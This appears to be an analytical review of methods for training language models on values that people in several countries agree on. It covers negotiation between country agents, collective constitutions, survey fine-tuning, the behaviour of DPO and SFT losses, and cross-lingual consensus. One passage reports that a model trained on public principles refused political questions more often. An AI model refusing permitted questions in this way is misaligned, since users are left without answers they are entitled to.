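If the agent repeated its opening guideline, consistency would be 1 and novelty 0. With an acceptance of 0.4, the utility would be 0.58, slightly lower than the new proposal's. Without the novelty term, repetition would score higher than the new proposal, 0.70 to 0.63, and the negotiation would make no progress.

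Novelty also changes the balance between consistency and acceptance. When the opening guideline is the closest earlier one, as it is here, novelty equals 1 minus consistency, and the top line of the formula becomes 3 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2. The agents therefore have more reason to move towards each other than they would under the 5:5 weighting alone.

The similarities come from a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Such programs are good at detecting when two sentences are about the same subject, but they often rate "leaders should criticise" and "leaders should not criticise" as close. A proposal can therefore gain "acceptance" by using the other side's words.

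Reaching a Nash equilibrium doesn't make the outcome fair, although Zhang and colleagues say that their method guarantees fairness. It means only that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium leaves both players worse off than cooperation would. The stopping rule doesn't require agreement either. Negotiations finished in fewer rounds when the team gave more weight to consistency and less to acceptance. The team calls this more efficient, but agents scored mainly on keeping to their opening positions may have no reason to add anything more.

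### Who moved in the published examples

In the negotiation about parents, the American agent's weight on personal autonomy fell from 1.00 to 0.75 and then to 0.67. The procedure described this to the other side as a concession, but step 3 would give the same numbers if the agent still put all its weight on autonomy. Averaging a weight of 1.00 with an equal split across the guidelines gives 0.75 when there are two guidelines and 0.67 when there are three.

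The Iraqi agent did change its position. Its weight on "Respect family decisions" fell from 1.00 to 0.23, and it gave 0.60 to a new guideline about weighing individual freedoms against cultural values. If the blend was half and half, the agent's underlying weight on family decisions had dropped to about 0.13. By the end, both agents rejected full parental control.

The other detailed example, on whether leaders should publicly criticise another country's immigration policies when these affect their own citizens, went the opposite way. Both agents finished with just over 0.6 on "Respect sovereignty" and said that leaders should not. This was close to the Iraqi agent's opening position, which had made an exception for human rights violations. When the same two agents held an ordinary debate, both ended by saying that leaders should criticise, as the American agent had argued from the start.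 Zhang and colleagues say that Western values dominated the debate and that the negotiated result was fair, although in both cases one side largely adopted the other's answer.

A broader comparison supports the team's claim better. For the United States and Thailand, the team plotted how far the final position on each topic was from each country's opening position. Negotiated positions were roughly halfway between the two, while positions reached through debate tended towards the American side.

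### What the acceptance scores measure

The team compared negotiation with two simpler methods. In "debate", the agents argue for several rounds until each endorses the other's position or time runs out. In "consultancy", each agent answers, then revises its answer once to account for the other culture. Eight agents make 28 possible pairs, but the team had the resources to run only seven.

The main measure uses perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. It compares the American agent's perplexity on the Iraqi agent's answer with the Iraqi agent's perplexity on the American agent's answer. A topic counts as accepted if the gap between the two is smaller after the negotiation than before. The table gives the percentage of topics accepted.

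| Pair | Negotiation | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Iraq | 91 | 55 | 54 |
| United States and Iraq | 83 | 20 | 28 |
| Russia and Mexico | 84 | 49 | 48 |
| United States and China | 77 | 19 | 23 |
| Denmark and Iraq | 87 | 48 | 53 |
| Spain and Thailand | 86 | 46 | 46 |
| United States and Thailand | 79 | 35 | 35 |
| **Average** | **83.9** | **38.9** | **41.0** |

Negotiation outperforms the simpler methods by a wide margin for every pair of agents. About half the topics would pass if the gap grew or shrank at random, and the simpler methods score close to that except when one agent is American.

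But a topic can count as accepted even if each agent's answer becomes less predictable to the other. If the two perplexities start at 12 and 8 and end at 30 and 29, the topic is accepted because the gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 1. If they end at 7 and 2 instead, each agent's answer has become more predictable to the other, but the topic fails because the gap has grown to 5. Negotiation also had an advantage, since its utility directly rewards text that resembles the other side's.

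The other measure, value self-consistency, is meant to show whether each culture kept its principles. A model rates each answer as for, against or neutral on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction, and the score is the share of ratings that stay the same from the first answer to the last. Negotiation averaged 56.4%, compared with 50.0% for both alternatives, a difference of less than one value in ten. For Spain and Thailand, negotiation scored slightly lower than both alternatives. The measure may also be noisy, because half of the consultancy agents' ratings changed even though Zhang and colleagues describe those agents as sticking to their original positions.

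Both measures depend on models judging models, so they are not evidence that Iraqis or Americans would accept the results. Models that interact may also converge on a compromise regardless of its merits. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that social interaction pushed groups of agents with different cultural backgrounds towards consensus and reduced the diversity of their values. In a case study where agents decided how to spend a shared budget, this narrowed the range of the group's decisions.

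### Fine-tuning on the negotiated answers

Zhang and colleagues then used the results to make preference pairs that favoured the more mutually agreeable answers over the agents' initial ones, and fine-tuned the agents on these pairs with DPO. Their study therefore tests the negotiated kind of consensus training.

The agents moved closer together on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but both moved towards its traditional end, so the one that started out more traditional ended up outside the range between their starting points. A simple compromise would have kept both within that range, although the team describes the new positions as balanced and moderate. One possible reason for the shift is that compromises tend to be worded in traditional terms. The published negotiations settled on phrases such as "respect sovereignty" and "cultural sensitivity", and training on many answers like these could affect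 how a model answers questions about religion or national pride.

The 2025 paper does not test the agents on topics outside the negotiation. It places them on the map using ten questions about subjects such as trust, God, abortion and homosexuality, all from the WVS, which the agents had already trained on. The team also did not give other agents the same amount of DPO training on one country's answers, so it is unclear how much of the movement came from the compromises themselves. They did use the MMLU-Pro test to check that the original country agents had kept their general abilities.

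*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later version, adds large-scale studies with human participants and fine-tunes several kinds of model on negotiation data. It reports higher-quality and more balanced consensus than the alternatives, and reductions in cultural distance of up to 95.53%. Human judgments are a better measure than perplexity, and would be most persuasive if they came from people in the countries that the agents represent. The 95.53% reduction is a best case, and a reduction in distance is weak evidence of quality by itself, because two models that gave the same bland answer to everything would have no distance between them.

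### Compromises that British participants endorsed

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to write statements that small groups would endorse. People in groups of four or five each wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted statements from these opinions, and the participants rated each statement for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

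The team used those ratings to fine-tune Chinchilla on the statements that people rated as well written, whatever position the statements took. They also used the ratings to train a second model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's own opinion. To answer a new question, the system writes 16 statements, predicts how much each group member would agree with each one, and picks the statement with the best score for the group.

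Bakker and colleagues tried combining the members' scores by taking the average, the product or the lowest score. They found no reliable difference between the three rules, perhaps because statements that raised the average score tended to raise the lowest one too.

The participants preferred the system's statements to those of an untrained Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time, though those members had not been trying to write a compromise. In 40.8% of cases where a question had divided a group, the system found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. That rate is impressive for a 2022 model, but the system still failed in most cases, even though all the participants lived in the same country.

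On topics held out of training, the system did about as well against other models as it did on familiar topics, and its best statement still beat the best human opinion 59.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can learn to draft compromises and apply that skill to new subjects. But the system learned to summarise other people's opinions, not to take a position of its own, so the result isn't evidence that a model trained on compromises will hold more widely acceptable values.

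In another experiment, the team sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but did not rate their quality reliably lower. A country left out of a negotiation might likewise disagree with a result that it considers well written.

All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the questions were about British politics. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the findings generalise, and suspect that the participants agreed more because they were similar. The procedure could work between countries, but the model that predicts agreement would need new training data, since it learned only from people in the UK.

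Later research on AI mediation has also relied on British participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a group statement, collects criticisms and revises it. It outperformed human mediators, and its results were replicated in a representative British sample. Groups were less divided afterwards, so some people had changed their minds. A developer who collects consensus data this way records what people think after a discussion, which may differ from what most people in their country think.

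### Principles that American voters supported

Collective Constitutional AI, for which Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, is closer to training on existing agreement, because its participants didn't bargain. A sample of 1,002 adults in the United States proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

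Unlike the WVS, this survey was about how a model should behave, and opinion was less divided than one might expect. The median statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.70, or about 84% agreement in each of the two opinion groups found in the voting.

Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions for Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and learns to favour the answers that fit them better. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

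The two models did equally well in tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But although the public model followed rules that people agreed on, its answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans, from the most liberal to the most conservative. According to the team, the public's principles about impartiality made the model refuse such questions more often.

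*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a principle needed at least 72% support in each of the two groups to pass the cut-off. But a community that makes up 5% of the population could unanimously reject a principle without affecting the result, unless the analysis treated it as a separate group.

Huang and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent the world. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, which would exclude many more people in some countries than in others. For places with little experience of AI, they recommend more explanation, more time for discussion, and a process adapted to local language and customs.

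Sampling only one country is less of a problem when the model is meant for that country. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that national AI projects repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution with public participation. The national public is the right group to consult for such projects, but the result would be single-culture data, even if many groups within the country took part.

### Participants from several countries

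There is some evidence that people can agree across a much deeper divide. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza each held a separate dialogue before the three groups held a joint one.

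Participants wrote anonymous answers to questions and voted on one another's. The team chose answers with broad support, partly by looking at each answer's lowest approval rate in any group, so that a larger side could not outvote a smaller one. GPT-4 models merged these answers into clear statements while keeping the participants' wording. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted again. The process ended with five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

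The participants had already chosen to work for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study and had few opportunities for controlled comparisons. The project also produced only ten statements in four months, while the Peking University team used 150,000 examples just to build its agents. A developer could use a model to expand the ten statements into thousands of examples, but the model's output would then determine what the agreement implies in cases the participants never discussed.

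In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had collected views on models' behaviour from more than 1,000 people worldwide and used them to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants often agreed with the existing text. Where they didn't, OpenAI made the final decision, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

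OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset from a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked several answers to each prompt and wrote their own criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid. OpenAI intends the data to show disagreements and trade-offs rather than identify one correct answer. A developer could still search it for criteria that people in different countries share, but if participants were split evenly, each country would have only about 53. At that sample size, an agreement rate near 50% within a country would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

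## Turning agreed answers into training examples

Suppose a developer knows from a survey that most Greeks and Indonesians say violence against others is never justifiable. To train a model on this, the developer has to write a prompt and decide what the model should answer, how much weight to give each country, and whether the example should look like a survey or a conversation. Depending on these choices, a model can learn quite different things from the same data.

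### The most common answer or the full distribution

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model finds the given answer unlikely:

SFT loss = −ln p(answer | prompt)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss for a long answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

Suppose that 60% of people in country A and 20% of people in country B answer "yes" to a question. If the prompt doesn't name the country and each country supplies the same number of answers, 40% of the examples say "yes". The average loss is then:

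Average loss = −0.4 × ln p(yes) − 0.6 × ln p(no)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%. At 60% it would be 0.75, because the loss would rise more on the "no" examples than it would fall on the "yes" examples. SFT therefore teaches a model the mix of answers in its training data, here 40% "yes", even though that is 20 points from the true figure in each country.

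The developer could instead label every example with its country's most common answer. All of A's examples would then have the label "yes" and all of B's "no", so the model would learn to answer "yes" 50% of the time. If the prompts named the country, it would learn to answer "yes" 100% of the time for A and 0% for B, and the data would omit the answers of the 40% of people in A who disagree with the majority.

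Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared these kinds of label. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on pooled data to predict how 22 groups of Americans answered survey questions, with the group named in the prompt. Some versions learned only each group's most common answer. Others learned from many copies of each question, with the answers in the same proportions as in the survey. The last learned the exact percentages.

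| Training labels | Error on Pew Research Center questions | Error on General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact percentages | 0.106 | 0.121 |

The error measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. On the Pew questions, training on the most common answer did only slightly better than giving every option the same probability, which would produce an error of 0.178.

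To train on exact percentages, Suh and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. For each option, it multiplies the human share h by ln(h/p), where p is the model's probability, and adds up the results. If 60% of people say "yes" and the model predicts 50%, the loss is 0.02. If the model predicts 90%, the loss is 0.31. The loss reaches zero when the model's percentages match the human ones. SFT on copies of a question, with answers in the same proportions as the human ones, leads to the same result. The main practical advantage of the Kullback–Leibler loss is that one example replaces 50 or 100 copies.

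The choice of label matters less for consensus data because most people give the same answer, but a consensus item can still have many dissenters. If the developer labels the violence item "never" for Indonesia, the model can't learn from that label that 31% of Indonesians chose something else.

### Naming the country and weighting the answers

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much naming the country in the prompt helps. They trained seven models on pooled World Values Survey data, using prompts such as "How would someone from Andorra answer the following question". They tested each model twice, once with the right country in the prompt and once with a random one.

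Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct's average match with human answers from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model still scored 0.786 when the prompt named the wrong country, so about 82% of the improvement didn't depend on naming the right country. For the other models, this share ranged from 47% to 90%. Much of what a model learns from pooled survey data seems to be how people in general spread their answers over the options.

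Developers who want to change what a model says when no country is mentioned should probably leave the country out of at least some training prompts. If every example begins with a phrase like "How would someone from Greece answer", the model learns to report Greek opinion, but its default answers may not change. Leaving out the country is safer with consensus data, because the right answer is roughly the same for every country in the sample.

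If the prompts don't name the country and country A supplies 90% of the answers in the example above, the model learns to answer "yes" 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% of the time. A's larger sample has turned a minority for "yes" into a majority.

Weighting countries by sample size is the hardest choice to defend, because sample size depends partly on how many interviews a survey team could pay for. Equal weights treat each country as a single culture and give each the same influence. Weighting by population treats each person equally, but it would give China more than 100 times the influence of Greece. Suh and colleagues gave each of their American groups the same number of training examples, although some, such as Muslims and atheists, made up less than 1% of respondents in a typical survey. The model improved by similar amounts for all 22 groups. The team suspects that the equal numbers were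 the reason, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

A consensus filter would drop this question. Only 20% of people in B say "yes" and 40% in A say "no", so neither answer has a majority in both countries. On questions that pass the filter, weights have much less effect. If 90% of people in A and 80% in B agree with a statement, the model learns 85% under equal weights and 89% if A supplies nine tenths of the data. This is an advantage of consensus data over pooled data, since the developer doesn't have to settle a political argument about whose answers should count for more.

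### Survey questions or conversation

Suh and Cao both kept the survey format. The model receives a question with lettered options, and training adjusts the probability it assigns to each letter. This keeps the data close to what people said and makes exact percentages easy to use. Suh's team made only small edits, for example turning a fragment about crosses into "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?"

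But people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and D. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that the values a model expresses in surveys often differ from those in its ordinary answers. Training a model to pick letters could therefore improve its survey results without changing its advice much.

Chat models also start further from human survey answers. In Suh's experiments, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had an error of 0.308 before fine-tuning because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.109 on the Pew questions, almost as good as the version without chat training. On the General Social Survey, its error after fine-tuning was 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the version without chat training.

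The alternative is to rewrite the survey answers as conversation. The Peking University negotiation study expanded each answer into paragraphs, and a method called PLURAL converts surveys into preference pairs. Conversational examples are closer to how people will use the model. But a survey respondent gives a verdict without reasons, so whoever rewrites the answer has to supply them. Greek and Indonesian respondents may condemn violence on different grounds, some religious and some not. If the rewritten answer says that violence is wrong because God forbids it, many of the people who agreed on the verdict would reject the reason. A developer could ask people from each country to check the finished examples, or keep the explanations short.

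Rewriting also makes it harder to preserve percentages. To express a 70/30 split, the developer can write seven answers on one side and three on the other, or write a single answer that describes the split. The first approach trains the model to take different sides on different occasions, while the second trains it to report disagreement. Users would see very different answers under the two approaches, even though both would look similar in a table of survey results.

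### What preference pairs teach

Besides preference pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a frozen copy of the model, called the reference. The loss depends on how far training has moved the probability of each response away from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, whose loss can be written in two steps:

Gap = β × [ln(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − ln(p(other) / p_ref(other))]

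DPO loss = −ln σ(gap), where σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

The first line is the scaled log-ratio gap. It starts at zero and grows as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other one. The function σ turns the gap into a probability, so a gap of 0 becomes 50% and a gap of 2.2 becomes 90%. The developer sets β, and a smaller value lets the model move further from the reference.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains where the formula comes from:

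1. In reinforcement learning from a reward, training raises the reward while keeping the model close to the reference.
2. For any set of rewards, the best model has a known form. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rearranging this gives the reward as β × ln(p/p_ref), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.
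4. The standard model of preferences says that the chance of someone preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The shared term cancels, leaving the gap above.

This is why DPO doesn't need a second model to predict preferences.

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and nine prefer the first. The nine pairs that favour the first response each push the gap up, and the tenth pushes it down. The strength of each push is the probability that σ currently gives to the opposite choice. When the gap reaches ln 9, or about 2.2, each of the nine pushes has a strength of 0.1 and the opposing push has a strength of 0.9, so they cancel and the gap stops growing. In general, if a share q of the pairs favours the first response, the gap settles at ln(q / (1 − q)).

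With five annotators on each side, the gap settles at zero and the model keeps whatever preference it had before training. The same happens if everyone in one country prefers the first response, everyone in another prefers the second, and the prompt doesn't name the country. The loss is the same whether two countries disagree completely or a single population is evenly split.

Suppose we apply DPO to the data from countries A and B, with "yes" and "no" as the two responses. If the countries have equal weight, 40% of the pairs favour "yes" and the gap settles at −0.41. If A supplies 90% of the data, the share rises to 56% and the gap settles at +0.24, so changing the weights changes which answer the model learns to favour.

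A small β can turn this small difference into a large one. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen set β to 0.1 in a study described below. At that value, the gap of 2.2 means that training multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. The table shows where a model that starts with even odds between "yes" and "no" would end up under each method if training continued until the loss was as low as possible.

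| Data | Share of "yes" in the data | Chance of "yes" after SFT | Chance of "yes" after DPO (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| A supplies nine tenths | 56% | 56% | 92% |

Developers usually stop training much earlier, so real models don't move this far, but they tend to move in the same direction. SFT tends to reproduce a division of opinion, while DPO with a small β tends to turn a narrow majority into a firm preference. DPO is therefore better suited to judgments people really agree on than to pooled data on contested ones.

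If a developer replaces the ten annotations with one majority label, the dissenting annotation no longer slows the growth of the gap. Every pair then favors the same answer, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

### Why the candidate responses matter

A preference pair can only teach a preference between the responses it contains. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidates writes only secular replies, no annotator can choose one that draws on faith.

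A limited set of responses is a particular danger for consensus data. Annotators in Greece and Indonesia might appear to agree only because the set left out the responses they would have disagreed about. A filter for high agreement would then select these items.

To find out how varied models' responses are, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as a request for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four responses. One was Llama 3.3's default answer. For most prompts, the other three were a balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite ends of one dimension of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

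The team gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which way each answer leaned. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values. By the team's measure, they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch because it leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. People chose that answer from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. The default usually leaned the same way as the other models' answers, so many people were happy with the kind of answer that models already give.

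The method may also exaggerate how much people vary. After these exclusions, a typical American's position is based on five or six choices, or about three per dimension. If people chose at random, their scores would scatter widely around "balanced", which is roughly the pattern the team found. Each model's score is an average over all the relevant prompts, so it varies much less by chance.

The team's test of candidate responses doesn't have this problem. They drew four answers at a time from the same model, as developers commonly do when collecting preferences, and checked whether at least one leaned towards traditional or survival values. The usual method draws each answer independently. The team's alternative, *negatively correlated sampling*, makes a response less likely to appear in a set that contains a similar one. They did this by asking a model to write four responses together that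 "represent diverse values".

| Sets of four with at least one response that leans towards | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

The instruction didn't mention either kind of value, so the models could evidently write such responses but rarely did by default. Making independent sampling more random didn't reliably help, because responses with different wording often expressed the same values.

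Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether a wider choice of responses improves training. They took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and made three sets of responses: independent ones from one model, independent ones from 21 models, and negatively correlated ones from one model. GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best fitted a chosen value, such as traditional values. The team trained two Llama models on the results with SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning.

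With independent answers, even from 21 models, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals about half the time, which is close to chance. With negatively correlated answers, they did so about 70–90% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can't learn a preference from pairs that barely differ on the relevant point. It doesn't establish that people would like the trained models better, because the same GPT-4o judge marked the training data and scored the results.

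The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. The published data are pooled. A developer could look for agreement among the 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated, but ten people are too few to measure agreement within each country.

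In the survey, preferences on these everyday prompts varied within each country but hardly at all between countries, even though the WVS questions behind the same two dimensions divide countries strongly. The team suspects that prompts such as a request for a wedding toast were too ordinary to bring out the national differences that appear in questions about abortion or the importance of God. A developer who plans to filter by country therefore can't assume that agreement or disagreement between countries in a values survey will carry over to the answers people there want from a chatbot.

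### Agreement among a model's own languages

Two methods from 2026 use the model's own answers in several languages instead of collecting judgments from people. Both work with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, such as popular sports and snacks, rather than about values.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, wanted to stop a model from changing its answer when the same user changes language. In their example, a British user who asks about literature gets Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. Their method, C-3PO, works as follows:

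1. The developer removes any mention of a country from a multiple-choice question and puts it to the model in eight languages.
2. The "consensus" is the answer that the most languages produce, provided that at least two languages produce it and no other answer ties with it.
3. The developer makes one preference pair for each language, with the consensus answer as the preferred response. The other response is the model's own answer in that language if it differed, or a random wrong option if it didn't.
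4. The developer drops some questions so that corrections to a few languages don't dominate the data, and trains the model on the rest with DPO.

When a question has four options, agreement among three of the eight languages can be enough for a consensus. Requiring at least five languages to agree did not significantly improve any of the three models the team tested, and it left fewer questions to train on.

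The team measured consistency with a chance-adjusted score, where 1 means identical answers in every language and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They also checked whether the models still answered questions about particular countries correctly, and whether they followed an instruction to answer as a person from a given country.

| Model | Consistency, before and after | Correct answers about the eight training countries | Answers that fit the assigned nationality |
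|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 62.7% → 62.4% | 42.4% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 69.8% → 62.0% | 49.9% → 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 72.7% → 71.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |

All three models became more consistent, by between 0.07 and 0.10, but Llama lost almost eight points of accuracy on the training countries and 5.5 on others. According to the team, Llama had adapted its answers to the language more strongly than the other models had, so a common answer overrode more of what it had learned about each culture.

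A softer version of the method recovered most of the loss, bringing Llama's accuracy back to 67.9% and its fit with the assigned nationality to 48.2%. This version sums each option's probability across languages, giving more weight to languages in which the model is confident, and skips questions where the top two options are close. When the model's answer in a language already matches the consensus, it uses the model's second choice as the rejected response.

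C-3PO also provides some evidence on the choice between survey format and conversation. Resck and colleagues trained only on multiple-choice questions, but in 29 of 30 comparisons the models also became more consistent when answering in their own words. Twelve of those improvements were statistically significant. The answers were short phrases about facts, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with a page of moral advice.

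The other method, from *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026), addresses the opposite problem. Soegeng and colleagues suspected that a model knows things about a culture that it can use in the local language but not in English. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question several times in each language. A program compared the answers within each language, and the language whose answers were more alike counted as the stronger one. The researchers then translated the most typical answer in that language and used it as the training target for the other language.

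Soegeng and colleagues report an average gain of 5.03% on English questions, though their country-by-country scores imply a gain of 5.37 percentage points, from 53.56 to 58.93. The model improved for all 16 countries and regions. When the team picked the target answer at random instead of by consistency, the English score reached only 55.86, so choosing by consistency accounts for more than half of the gain.

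In local languages the average barely changed, from 45.72 to 45.87, but results varied widely. Accuracy on Spanish questions about Spain rose by more than nine points. Accuracy in Amharic, the language used for Ethiopia, fell from 4.24% to 1.69%, and Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese also lost about three points each. The team blames a shortage of training data in some of these languages.

This method chooses the answer from the language in which the model responds most consistently. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't check whether answers agree across languages. If the model gives varied answers in English and nearly identical ones in Korean, the method chooses the Korean answer. Repeating an answer is some evidence that a model has learned it well, but a model can repeat a stereotype as consistently as a fact.

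### Why agreement between languages is not agreement between peoples

Eight answers from one model all depend on the same training, so the same bias can appear in every language. The consensus answers in C-3PO show signs of this. For Gemma, the share of answers associated with the United States was 13.6% before training but 17.3% among the consensus answers used as targets. The trained model did not pick up this skew, and its share was 12.4%. But a developer who used the consensus answers as a record of what cultures share would still have given American answers extra weight.

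Languages also don't correspond neatly to peoples. Resck and colleagues pair Spanish with Mexico and Arabic with Algeria, but both languages are spoken in many countries. A vote among languages can't reflect disagreement between Mexicans and Spaniards, and it leaves out people whose language the developer didn't include. A model's answers are also the poorest guide to what speakers think in the languages where it performs worst.

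A developer who compares models' answers in different languages could also overestimate how much cultures disagree. In the Community Alignment survey, people in India had much the same spread of preferences as people in the other four countries, yet some models shifted towards traditional and survival values when they answered in Hindi rather than English.

Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only when the user's culture is explicit, and warn that someone could use it to impose one culture's answers in every language. C-3PO has promising results for cases where the culture is explicit. A developer looking for shared values could use a model's agreement across languages to find candidate items quickly, but would still need to ask people in each country whether they agree with those items.

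## Comparing the result with training on one culture

A developer with a consensus dataset still has to find out whether it produces a better model than one country's data would. Several research teams have compared one model for many cultures with a separate model for each, and they disagree about which works better. But these teams trained their shared models on pooled data, rather than only on judgments that people in different countries agree on.

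### What a fair comparison needs

The developer trains several copies of the same base model, each on different data. One copy gets consensus data, another gets pooled data, and one copy per country gets only that country's data. The number of examples, the training method and the prompt format are the same for every copy. The developer then scores every model on every country's answers.

It is hard to give the pooled and single-country models equal amounts of data. Suppose ten countries supply 1,000 examples each. If the pooled model learns from all 10,000 and each single-country model from its own 1,000, the pooled model might do better only because it saw more survey questions. This is a real possibility because Cao and colleagues found that much of the benefit of survey training remained even when the prompt named the wrong country. Giving the pooled model 100 examples per country removes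 this advantage, but leaves it with less data about each country than the single-country model has. A developer can decide which model to deploy by comparing them with all the data used, but needs equal totals to isolate the effect of mixing countries.

Topics are even harder to match, because a consensus filter keeps questions about violence and drops those about casual sex. If the Greek model learns from both subjects, it may differ from the consensus model only because it covers more topics. If it learns only from the agreed items, its data will be almost the same as the consensus data, since 90% of Greeks give the agreed answer on violence. The developer probably needs both versions of the Greek model, plus a pooled model trained on a dataset randomly cut to the size of the consensus one. Without the pooled model, nobody could tell whether filtering for agreement did more than shrink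 the data.

The invented scores below show how the results might look for three countries. A score of 100 would mean a perfect match with a country's answers.

| Training data | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A only | 85 | 70 | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| Country B only | 70 | 85 | 61 | 72 | 61 |
| Country C only | 55 | 64 | 85 | 68 | 55 |
| Consensus | 76 | 78 | 74 | 76 | 74 |

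The consensus model has the highest average score and by far the highest minimum, but in every country the local model beats it by 7 to 11 points. Which result matters more depends on whether the developer knows where a user comes from. The right local model scores 85 and a wrong one averages 62.5, so a system that picks the right model 60% of the time does as well as the consensus model, and a more accurate system does better. A study that tests each local model only in its own country doesn't measure how much the score drops when a user gets the wrong one.

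### One model for all cultures or one for each

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) found that separate models for each culture did better than one shared model. The researchers used GPT-4 to write about ten variations of each of 50 World Values Survey questions, which gave roughly 550 examples per culture. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, defined by language, and once on all nine datasets together. Across 59 tests, the separate models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, while the shared model beat it by more than 4%.

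Li and colleagues suggest that data from different cultures became intertwined in the shared model. This is plausible, because the nine datasets contain the same questions with different answers, and only a short instruction such as "You are an Arabic chatbot" indicates which answer applies. A lack of data can't explain the shared model's lower score, because it had nine times as many examples as each separate model. Too much repetition might explain it, since each question appeared in about 100 of the shared model's examples, and performance fell on every task when the team doubled the number of variations for the separate models from 500 to 1,000.

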